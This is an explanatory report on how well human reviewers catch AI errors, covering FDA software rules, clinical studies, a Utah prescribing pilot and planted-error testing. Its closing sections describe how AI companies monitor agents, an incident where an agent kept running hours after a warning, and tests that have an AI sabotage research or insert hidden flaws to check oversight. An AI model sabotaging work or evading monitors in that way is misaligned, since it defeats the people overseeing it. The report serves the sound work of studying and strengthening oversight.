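The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much of the software that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients. In 2016, Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act. To be exempt, a program must meet all four of the Act's conditions. FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) explains how the agency interprets them.

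| Condition for the exemption | Example of software that fails it |
|---|---|
| It does not analyze medical images, or signals from tests and sensors | A program that marks suspicious spots on a scan |
| It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines | A program that builds a 3D model of the airways from a scan |
| It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations | A calculator that tells diabetic patients how much insulin to take |
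| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, and so need not rely primarily on them | An alarm for a life-threatening infection |

The fourth condition is much like a controllability credit. FDA recommends that developers meet it by telling doctors what information the program uses, how they built and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's record. One of FDA's examples is a program that reads a patient's records and lists follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor has the time and training to check the list, but the program remains a device because its developer doesn't adequately disclose which facts it takes from the records or which of them affected the list.

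FDA doesn't count a doctor's review in an emergency, since the doctor is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to check the advice. A program that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can avoid regulation, but FDA regulates the same program if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that FDA doesn't say how far ahead a program must predict to avoid regulation. Programs that advise patients directly remain devices, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

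The rule treats time sensibly, but it depends on whether a doctor could check the advice, not on how often doctors catch mistakes. FDA says developers may need to test usability "in some cases", but those tests might show only that doctors understand what is on the screen. Enough time doesn't guarantee a good review either. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice misled AI-trained doctors even though they had an average of more than 12 minutes per case.

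The four conditions also don't cover severity. A program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient can qualify for the exemption if it explains the ranking well enough. The government can withdraw the exemption from software that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm, but it must first give notice, take comments and issue a formal order. Under the limited-credit view, the chemotherapy program's developer would have to provide strong evidence from the start.

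### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The 2026 guidance is more permissive than the version it replaced. In 2022, FDA treated a program that gave one specific answer as a device, so developers had to offer a list of options. According to the law firm Covington, developers struggled with this rule because they seemed to need a list even when only one treatment made sense. Critics of the 2022 version, including a senior senator, argued that FDA was adding conditions that Congress never wrote. FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. It also tolerates some risk scores.

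A list can seem to offer a choice without making anyone think harder. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong diagnoses most often when they saw a list, so dropping the list may reduce safety very little.

Other objections go in opposite directions. Gonzalez and Newberger note that FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, and question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score without proper validation can mislead a doctor. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* reports that FDA's concern about automation bias is controversial, because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and FDA cites only a 2004 aerospace paper to support the concern. That is weak evidence, but later medical experiments support the general concern. They give less support to FDA's claim that urgency makes the bias worse. In Rosbach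 and colleagues' study, time limits made pathologists' mistakes larger but not more frequent.

The guidance hardly mentions AI, although FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation, and this leaves a practical problem for chatbots. With a simple program, a developer can show a doctor the guideline it follows and the facts that triggered it. A language model can produce a similar explanation, but as Sánchez points out, explanations written after the fact don't reproduce the calculation inside the model. A doctor may therefore approve advice because its explanation is plausible, without having checked the advice's actual basis.

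### Doctors who approve AI-drafted messages

More than 100 health systems use AI to help doctors answer patients' messages, and the doctor is supposed to correct each draft before sending it. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to edit AI drafts of replies to 18 invented patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, one failed to address signs of a possible blood clot, and one wrongly attributed a child's dangerous diabetes complication to a stomach bug.

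PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 doctors missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only five doctors noticed the problem with the child. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

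Practicing doctors who faced no emergency corrected a third of the errors, which reduced the number of errors by a factor of only 1.5. But four errors are too few for a precise estimate, and nobody in the experiment answered patients without AI, so some doctors might have missed the child's diabetes anyway.

Two of the four errors were failures to recognize something urgent. A doctor can correct a wrong drug name by reading the draft, but has to think about the patient's symptoms to realize that the draft should have sent the child to a hospital. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes omissions as especially hard to catch, because busy doctors have to go beyond the patient's question and run through their own checklist.

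Careful review also takes time that the AI is supposed to save. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York University study in which drafts saved about 20 seconds per reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which found that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covered 35 studies of AI drafts and found that time savings were inconsistent and that nearly all drafts in real use needed editing. A hospital that buys the software to save time may therefore have to choose between saving time and doing the careful review that makes the software acceptable.

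*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. Telling the AI what to change took the doctors less effort than editing the text themselves, but it was less precise and introduced errors.

### Doctors who approve notes of their own appointments

Doctors seem to do better with an AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the medical note. They were in the room, so they can compare the draft with what they remember. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined notes from 200 appointments and found that doctors and other clinicians mostly corrected clinical facts, such as test orders, symptoms and prescriptions, and changed the style much less often.

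The best result comes from speech recognition, an older technology. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into medical notes, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That roughly eightfold reduction is close to the usual ceiling for operators in chemical plants. But speech recognition often produces a wrong word that makes no sense in its sentence, and a modern AI scribe's mistakes are likely to read more smoothly.

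*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one fabrication in 50 AI drafts, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who edited this draft, all but the least experienced removed it. The study also found six omissions. But when the same doctors wrote these notes by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, so most of the omissions were probably unimportant, and the AI would have looked worse than it was without this comparison.

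*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger trial at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts for errors. They found that 19 of these (5.3%) contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left in place. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the doctor's plan, and another wrongly recorded diabetes.

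At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained a serious error. In the 960 cases with editing records, doctors left 15% of the drafts unchanged. If serious errors were as common in those drafts as in the rest, about 60 drafts with a serious error would have entered patients' records across the whole trial. The true number may be lower because doctors have less reason to edit a good draft. It could also be higher, because the doctors assessed drafts of their own appointments and the 5.3% leaves out any error they didn't recognize.

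Taylor and colleagues recommend that hospitals track how much doctors edit the drafts. A fall in editing is worth investigating, but like a fall in reported errors, it could mean either that the drafts have improved or that doctors have stopped reading them closely.

### When doctors lose practice

A reviewer has to do some of the work unaided to catch what the AI misses. Bainbridge warned that operators lose the skill to do a job themselves when a machine does it for them, and a 2025 study from Poland offers the first direct evidence of this in medicine.

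During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centers that introduced this AI. The study compared colonoscopies the doctors performed *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%, which is 60 fewer per 1,000 procedures.

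The study doesn't prove that AI weakened the doctors' skills. Nobody assigned patients at random, and the mix of patients examined without AI may have changed, for example if doctors began to use AI on the patients most likely to have growths. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts. Since the study covered only procedures without AI, it can't show how often doctors using AI miss a growth that the software fails to mark.

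AI still helps while it is switched on. In a randomized trial with 685 patients, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for a gain of that size. But it should not rely on a detection rate measured before the AI arrived, or assume that its doctors can simply take over during an outage. Regular sessions without AI would give doctors practice and show the hospital whether their skills are slipping, though the patients in those sessions would lose the AI's help.

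### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that doctors and AI can work safely together comes from Sweden's MASAI trial. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the normal practice in Sweden's screening program. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskiest images. Sánchez reports the results.

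| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, from 2,000 readings per 1,000 women to roughly 1,100, and they spent more of those readings on the women most likely to have cancer. This is similar to the best strategy in the code review example, which was to read the riskiest third of the changes, except that here the AI could identify the risky cases and a person still looked at every case.

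The last row of the table matters most for assurance because it covers cancers that appeared between screenings. The radiologists and the AI often both missed these cancers, so the trial counted failures that nobody noticed at the time. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the lighter workload did not lead to many more missed cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm. It also tested only one AI in one country.

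These results are compatible with the British experiment in which experienced readers found only 39% of the cancers that an AI had missed. Suppose the AI flags 85 of 100 cancers and radiologists act on 75 of them. If they also find 39% of the 15 it doesn't flag, they find about 81 in all, compared with 74 for two radiologists without AI. The radiologists catch few of the cancers the AI misses, but it misses few enough that patients are still better off.

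For that reason, MASAI is better evidence for the whole system than for human review on its own. Its results would justify using the same AI in the same way, but not using a weaker AI on the grounds that radiologists will catch its additional errors.

Few medical AI systems undergo a trial like this before hospitals adopt them. Hundreds of US hospitals used a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors had been responding to these alerts for years, but Sánchez explains that they saw them one patient at a time and could not judge the overall error rate.

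### Utah's plan to review less over time

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

1. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
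2. Up to the 500th patient, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, a doctor checks a sample every week.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology. Nolla must still follow every law the agreement doesn't expressly waive.

The pilot is a sensible place to try reducing review. The wrong acne cream usually causes irritation that ends when the patient stops using it, and the short list prevents the AI from prescribing anything much more dangerous. But some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy, and a rash that looks like acne may be something else.

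But the number of patients is weak evidence by itself. The table shows what Nolla could conclude, with 95% confidence, if doctors reviewed every case and found no serious errors.

| Cases reviewed | Highest likely error rate if doctors catch every error | Highest likely error rate if doctors catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The last column uses the share of errors that doctors corrected in Biro and colleagues' experiment. Reviewing acne prescriptions may well be easier, but Nolla would have to test its reviewers to know which column applies.

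In the second stage, a patient may already be using the wrong cream when the doctor finds the error. Before then, Nolla should show how many prescriptions the doctors changed and why. If they corrected five of the first 100, their approval was preventing mistakes and should continue. If they corrected none, either the AI is very good or the doctors were approving prescriptions without checking them carefully, and planting a few errors would help show which. Nolla should also show that the later reviews happen soon enough to stop a harmful treatment.

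Moving to a weekly sample requires evidence that the sample would reveal a new problem quickly. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a week, a doctor checks 20 of them, and an update makes 1% of the prescriptions wrong. Even a doctor who recognizes every error would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and by then about 150 patients would have received a wrong prescription. A doctor who recognizes a third of errors would need about 45 weeks, which is most of the pilot.

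Nolla could shorten the delay by checking a larger sample of patients, or by checking more of those for whom an error would matter most, such as pregnant patients. It could also go back to reviewing every case for a while after each update to the AI, because results from the first 500 patients are weak evidence about a model that has since changed.

The argument for reducing review is that doctors can't keep checking every case. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical advice from language models, argues that such review is neither scalable nor sustainable, and expects doctors to shift towards auditing AI systems. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month, which can't pay for much of a doctor's time. But an audit doesn't protect patients whose cases it doesn't check. By the third stage, Nolla would need nearly as much evidence about the AI as it would if no doctor were involved.

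### When the AI is more accurate than the doctor

A study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026 challenges the assumption behind most arguments for review, that the doctor knows better than the AI. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist doctors worked through difficult simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of cases and doctors with reference materials were right in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

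Suppose such a doctor reviews the system's diagnoses in 100 of the difficult cases, and the system is wrong in 17. If the doctor is equally likely to be right in every case, the doctor would get about 6 of those 17 right but would also disagree with about 53 of the system's 83 correct diagnoses. A doctor who overruled the system at every disagreement would correct 6 errors and add 53, which would lower accuracy from 83% to the doctor's own 36%.

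A real reviewer should do better than that, because recognizing a good diagnosis is easier than finding it. But a doctor who corrects 6 errors makes the system more accurate only if they overrule fewer than 6 of the 83 correct diagnoses, or about 7%. In Goh and colleagues' trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, so a reviewer may not be good at judging which diagnoses to overrule.

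*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that the value of a doctor's review depends less on the doctor's overall accuracy than on whether the doctor and the AI fail on different patients. A less accurate reviewer can still help. For example, a nurse who could never diagnose a rare disease may know that the patient has stopped taking a drug that the records still list. But if the AI simply fails on the hardest cases, the doctor will probably miss most of them too, and the review will add little except mistaken objections to the AI's correct answers.

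Microsoft's results probably exaggerate the gap between its AI and doctors in ordinary hospitals. 박 (2026), in the Korean report *의사보다 낫네*, notes TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult. The study also compared diagnoses in a simulation, so it "did not establish patient outcomes", according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A doctor at the bedside may notice something missing from the written facts of a simulated case. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital, which should give a better idea of what doctors add.

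If the gap holds up, hospitals will have to give reviewers a different job. A doctor could confirm that the AI has the right facts, ask whether the patient would accept the treatment, and require another test before anything irreversible. When the doctor and the AI disagree, getting a further test or a specialist's opinion is safer than automatically following either one. But in most disagreements, the AI would have been right and the extra test unnecessary.

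Software qualifies for the Cures Act exemption only if its developer intends doctors to rely on their own judgment and not primarily on the software. This rule protects patients when doctors are more accurate than the software, but doctors who follow it could make their patients' care worse when the software is right more than twice as often as they are.

Developers can instead show that an AI is safe to use without a reviewer. Sánchez describes a system that detects diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. In a trial with 900 patients, it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of those who didn't, which met targets its developers had set in advance. That kind of evidence is easier to collect for a system that detects one disease than for a system that might diagnose anything.

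Requiring it for every tool would also deny some patients help that is already better than none. *First, do NOHARM* found that taking no action had more potential for harm than the medical advice of any language model tested. An AI should have to match a specialist if the patient would otherwise see one. A lower standard could still prevent harm when the patient would otherwise see nobody, provided that the developer has measured the AI's errors and doesn't rely on a doctor to catch them.

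## How to measure whether errors will be caught

A developer that wants to rely on a doctor, a programmer or a clerk to catch an AI's errors has to measure the reviewer's performance as well as the AI's. In experiments, people have corrected between a fifth and nearly nine-tenths of an AI's errors, so a developer can't safely use a figure measured on someone else's reviewers.

A company can estimate how often its own reviewers catch errors by planting some in the work they review. It has to make the errors realistic, keep them hidden from the reviewers, and avoid claiming more than a small test can support. Car manufacturers have dealt with the problem of small tests for years.

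### Testing drivers

A European code of practice for driver-assistance systems describes how manufacturers can test whether drivers can handle a dangerous situation. The manufacturer recruits 20 ordinary drivers, creates the situation and counts how many cope. If all 20 do, the manufacturer can claim that at least 85% of drivers would.

The claim is well below 100% because a small group of drivers could all succeed by luck. If 85% of all drivers could cope, 20 drivers chosen at random would all succeed about 4% of the time (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.04), which is within the 5% risk of error that engineers usually accept. If the share were just below 90%, all 20 would succeed about 12% of the time, which is too often for the test to support a claim of 90%.

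The table shows how many drivers a manufacturer needs for a claim at 95% confidence.

| Share of drivers who can cope | Drivers needed if nobody fails | If one fails | If two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Twenty successes are too few to show the 90% controllability required for the middle class in ISO 26262, and the best class would require 299. The manufacturer must also set the number of drivers in advance. If it adds drivers after each failure until the results meet the threshold, the risk of error rises above 5%.

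In *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, Wiggerich used the code's rule at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. Thirty-nine people drove the same Tesla model behind another car on a test track for half an hour, 20 with Autopilot on and 19 by hand. The car in front then swerved about a second before it would have hit a stationary target. Autopilot gave no early warning, and the Tesla could not avoid the target without the driver's help.

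None of the 19 manual drivers hit the target, but 3 of the 20 Autopilot drivers did, so the system failed the test. Although 17 of the 20 Autopilot drivers (85%) avoided the target, the manufacturer could claim a success rate of no more than 66%, because a group of 20 would still do this well about one time in 20 if the true rate were 66%.

The difference in collisions between the Autopilot and manual drivers was small enough to be due to chance. But about half of the Autopilot drivers came within a second of a collision, and none of the manual drivers did. In a small group, measuring how close people come to failure can reveal a problem that counting failures leaves uncertain.

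Each of these drives took about 35 minutes and required three experimenters. Testing 299 drivers on one fault in one situation would therefore take about 174 hours on the track. Engineers who have analyzed such tests consider the effort unjustifiable in most cases, especially when the results don't carry over to other systems. They suggest testing only situations that are common and strongly affect whether drivers cope.

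Manufacturers can instead ask experts to rate how controllable a situation is. Galaske, Farid and Bengler found in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* that experts' ratings in a simulator varied about as much as ordinary drivers' ratings, though the experts tended to be more critical. A similar study, *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015), compared 15 experts with 49 ordinary drivers in seven scenarios.

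Experts who are too cautious err on the safe side. But both studies compared one group's judgments with another's, so we can't tell from them how many drivers would crash. If an AI company asks its managers how good its reviewers are, its evidence is even weaker, because the managers benefit from a favorable answer.

### A planted-error test for reviewers

Reviewers are easier to test than drivers in one respect. A hidden target surprises a driver only once, but a clerk can check dozens of planted errors in a month of ordinary work. For the company whose AI agent prepares payments, a test could work like this:

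1. List the errors that could cause harm, sort them by severity, and write down how a clerk could recognize each one.
2. Hide examples in real batches of payments, at close to the agent's real error rate. Have separate software stop any planted payment that a clerk approves.
3. For each planted error, record whether the clerk noticed it, whether they corrected it, and how long that took.
4. Count the correct payments that clerks wrongly rejected.
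5. Calculate the share caught and its lower bound for each level of severity.
6. Repeat the test at fixed intervals, and whenever the agent, the approval screen or the workload changes.

The company's records of past errors can be used for the first step, but they contain only errors that somebody noticed. They may lack omissions in particular. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that none of them caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. People may miss different kinds of errors, but the payment test should also include omissions, such as a refund that the agent failed to deduct.

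Where in the work an error begins also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to trace what went wrong in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original fault typically entered about 18% of the way through, and the agents then built on it. A test that only changes a number in the finished payment would miss this kind of error. The company could instead give the agent a wrong supplier record at the start and let it produce a consistent set of documents from that record.

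Planting errors at a realistic rate makes the test slow. If clerks approve 2,000 payments a week and the agent gets one in 1,000 wrong, matching that rate means planting two errors a week. Planting 29 errors would take about 15 weeks, and planting 299 would take almost three years. Planting errors in 3% of payments would cut the time for 299 to five weeks, but clerks who see an error every 33 payments will probably be more alert than clerks who see one every 1,000. A company that needs results sooner could use the higher rate and treat the measured catch rate as optimistic.

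Scoring needs strict rules as well. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study with eight planted defects. Participants got credit for a defect only if the grader could point to words they had written about it. One defect was that an analysis of who had adopted an AI tool left out everyone who had never used it, so nobody could calculate an adoption rate from it. A general remark that the data needed checking would not show that a reviewer had found this defect.

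*EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed set of measures for AI in companies, distinguishes the share of planted defects that reviewers detect from the share of defective outputs that they accept. It also includes review minutes per task, but none of its oversight measures covers correct outputs that reviewers reject. Companies need to count those too, because a clerk who rejected every payment would have a perfect detection rate.

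Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs by AI agents. In 31% of them, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Because the study left out runs in which a good response had prevented failure, it can't show that correction rarely works. The results still show why a company shouldn't count a warning as a correction.

### How much a result supports

The arithmetic for drivers also applies to planted errors. In each row below, the clerks caught 85%.

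| Planted errors caught | Lower bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 66% |
| 85 of 100 | 78% |
| 850 of 1,000 | 83% |

The difference affects how much evidence the developer needs about the AI. In the earlier example, which allowed at most 10 harmful errors to get through in 10,000 outputs, a developer who claimed that reviewers catch 85% of errors would need about 450 tests without an error. At 66%, it would need about 1,000. If the developer planted 80 more errors and reviewers caught the same share, it would need several hundred fewer tests than that.

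These bounds hold only if each planted error is a separate piece of evidence. If three clerks check 100 errors, the result is strong evidence about those three but much weaker evidence about the 50 others who do the same job. The company should spread the errors over many clerks, shifts and offices, and widen the margin if results differ greatly between them.

An average can also hide poor results on the errors that matter most. Suppose the company plants 80 wrong amounts and 20 changes to a supplier's bank details. Reviewers could catch 80% of these errors while missing every change to the bank details. The company can usually recover money lost to a wrong amount, but a changed bank detail could send money to a criminal for good.

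| Type of error | Caught | Share caught | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount | 76 of 80 | 95% | 89% |
| Changed bank details | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% |
| All errors | 85 of 100 | 85% | 78% |

Clerks missed more than half of the severe errors, although the overall catch rate looks respectable. A clerk can catch a wrong amount by comparing it with the invoice, but this check can miss false bank details because a forged invoice may contain the same ones as the payment. If the company used the average catch rate to decide how much evidence to require, it would require too little where an error could do the most damage. It should grant credit for review separately for each kind of error, and plant at least 29 errors of each kind for which it hopes to claim a 90% catch rate.

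### What airports have learned

Airports have planted errors in ordinary work for decades. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report it, the software shows that the threat was fake, and the screener checks the bag again without it. In 2000, the US aviation authority was preparing to use this software to track each screener's responses, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000).

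*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analyzes nearly 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Software inserted a fake threat into the X-ray images of 2.9% of bags. The researchers also had results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

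Screeners who found more of the fake threats also did better in the covert tests, so fake-threat scores can show which screeners need help. But the scores were too high to use as detection rates. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, while their average for fake threats rose over the four years to around 90%. At those rates, they would miss about twice as many real threats as their fake-threat scores would predict. Earlier research at an international airport had found that about a third of the fake threat images looked unrealistic to screeners, and some images can be recognized as fake.

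Buser and colleagues could not tell whether scores rose because screeners became more skilled or because they had seen the same images before. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images each year, so screeners could come to recognize many of the rest. An AI company that reuses planted errors will have the same problem and should retire those that nearly everyone catches. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommends a large collection of threats that represents what screeners need to find.

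The airport data also show that detection depends heavily on difficulty. The researchers' statistical model predicts that screeners who find 90% of items in the simplest covert tests would find about 52% in the most complex ones. The true gap may be smaller, because the airport's staff reassessed each test's difficulty after learning the result, and a miss can make a test look harder.

Comparing individual screeners takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that each screener had to see about 100 fake threats before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. When a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 80%, which took 214 fake threats on average. A company that only wants to measure its whole team's performance needs far fewer per person.

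The study has no figures for false alarms. Screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system did not record which rejections were mistakes. Clerks query payments for many reasons too, so the company should have them state the reason for each query.

### Testing reviewers at AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI have tested their automated monitors with planted flaws, but none has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) want governments to set a standard for testing these reviewers this way. They point out that US rules already require clinical laboratories to process test samples alongside patients' samples, without knowing the correct results for the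 test samples.

Under this proposal, a company would plant flaws throughout its AI agents' work, such as code with a hidden way in for attackers, and report the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers missed. It would also plant flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and count how often managers reject them.

A combined figure is useful to the public, but it is a poor measure of human reviewers, who see almost none of the work. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people review about 50. If monitors passed 30 of 1,000 planted flaws to reviewers, who recognized 24, the reviewers would have caught 80% of the flaws they saw but only 2.4% of all the flaws planted. A developer needs both percentages before it claims credit for human review.

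Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to measure the time from an agent's action to the monitor's warning, from the warning to human review, and from review to a remedy. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, its monitor raised a warning within 15 minutes and a person began to look three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the agent for another 2.5 hours. A test that ended when the reviewer noticed the problem would have missed most of the delay.

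Average times can also hide long delays in a crisis. If an incident produced 5,000 warnings, reviewing them at 50 a week would take 100 weeks. A company would surely add reviewers in an emergency, but it can't know how many warnings they could handle without a test. It could run one by planting many errors on a single day.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for AI companies, two of which concern how well oversight works. In one, the company instructs an AI to sabotage research, insert hidden flaws or manipulate test results, then reports how often its oversight catches the attempt. The company has to run this experiment in a sealed copy of its research environment to prevent real harm. Chan and colleagues warn that the sealed copy makes the test less realistic, and that an AI told to cheat may behave differently from one that cheats unprompted.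 Bodkin and colleagues, who propose comprehension audits, object that the experiment mainly tests automated oversight rather than people's understanding.

The other measure uses defects found in work that AI has already done. For a random sample of outputs, the company records what kind of review each received, what defects people found, how severe they were, and whether people found them during review, before release or after release. It then reports the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

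Such a record has a great advantage over a planted test because it uses real errors, but it can only set an upper limit on the share caught. If reviewers found 60 defects and users later found another 15, the reviewers seem to have caught 80%. If 45 more defects remain undiscovered, the reviewers caught only 50%. The company also can't simply compare closely reviewed work with lightly reviewed work, because people tend to look hardest at the riskiest changes.

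The two methods work best together. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors, but users keep finding serious defects of a kind that nobody planted, the company should add that kind to the next test. Chan and colleagues rate both methods as hard to carry out, and Bodkin and colleagues add that looking back reveals a decline only after the defects have got through.

### How much review a reliability target needs

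Measuring how well reviewers catch errors also helps a company decide which outputs reviewers need to see. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called READY for working out how much human review an AI agent needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. They tested it on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan.

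Each AI answers the question and states its confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a person. The reliability of the whole system is then:

reliability = share accepted without review × accuracy of those answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The researchers chose a threshold for each AI on half of the cases and checked it on the other half. An AI qualified only if the lower bound on the system's reliability reached the 76% target. They assumed that reviewers would settle 90% of their cases correctly, but also calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each AI would still qualify.

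| AI model | Correct without review | Share of cases a person must review | Lowest reviewer success rate that still qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 89% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | Does not qualify at any rate |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its stated confidence predicted its mistakes less well. A company that looked only at accuracy would have chosen GLM-5.2 over the other three models, but GLM-5.2 failed even with perfect reviewers because it sent them too few cases.

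A company can test its reviewers against the figures in the last column. If they settled 17 of 20 cases correctly, the company couldn't yet rely on them. Their measured accuracy would be 85%, but its lower bound would be 66%, which is below the 68% required for Sonnet 5. Chatrath and colleagues recommend using the lower bound when a company has measured its reviewers.

A reviewer's success rate in READY covers all the cases they see, including some the AI already got right, so it differs from the share of the AI's errors they correct. Judging by Sonnet 5's overall accuracy, about 46% of the answers it sent for review were probably correct. If reviewers left all of those alone, they would reach a 68% success rate by correcting about 40% of the wrong answers, but would need to correct about 82% to reach the assumed 90%. Few groups in the experiments on faulty AI advice did that well, so the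 90% assumption looks optimistic.

The assumption also limits what the method can achieve. No system in the study could exceed 90% reliability, because reviewers could do no better than that. To reach a target of 85%, every AI needed people to review more than 90% of cases. The 76% target is only slightly better than what most of these models achieved without review, and many hospitals would want much more. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to repeat the whole procedure to find out, since Chatrath and colleagues require a new test after any important change to the agent, its tools or the kind of case it handles.

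### What the tests can't measure

People who know about a test may work more carefully. The airport's screeners knew the software was monitoring them. Pistillo and colleagues expect such tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in real work. A secret test is difficult to keep hidden for months, and employees may resent it. Airports use covert tests alongside the projected images, and a company could similarly have outsiders submit a few forged invoices without warning the payments team.

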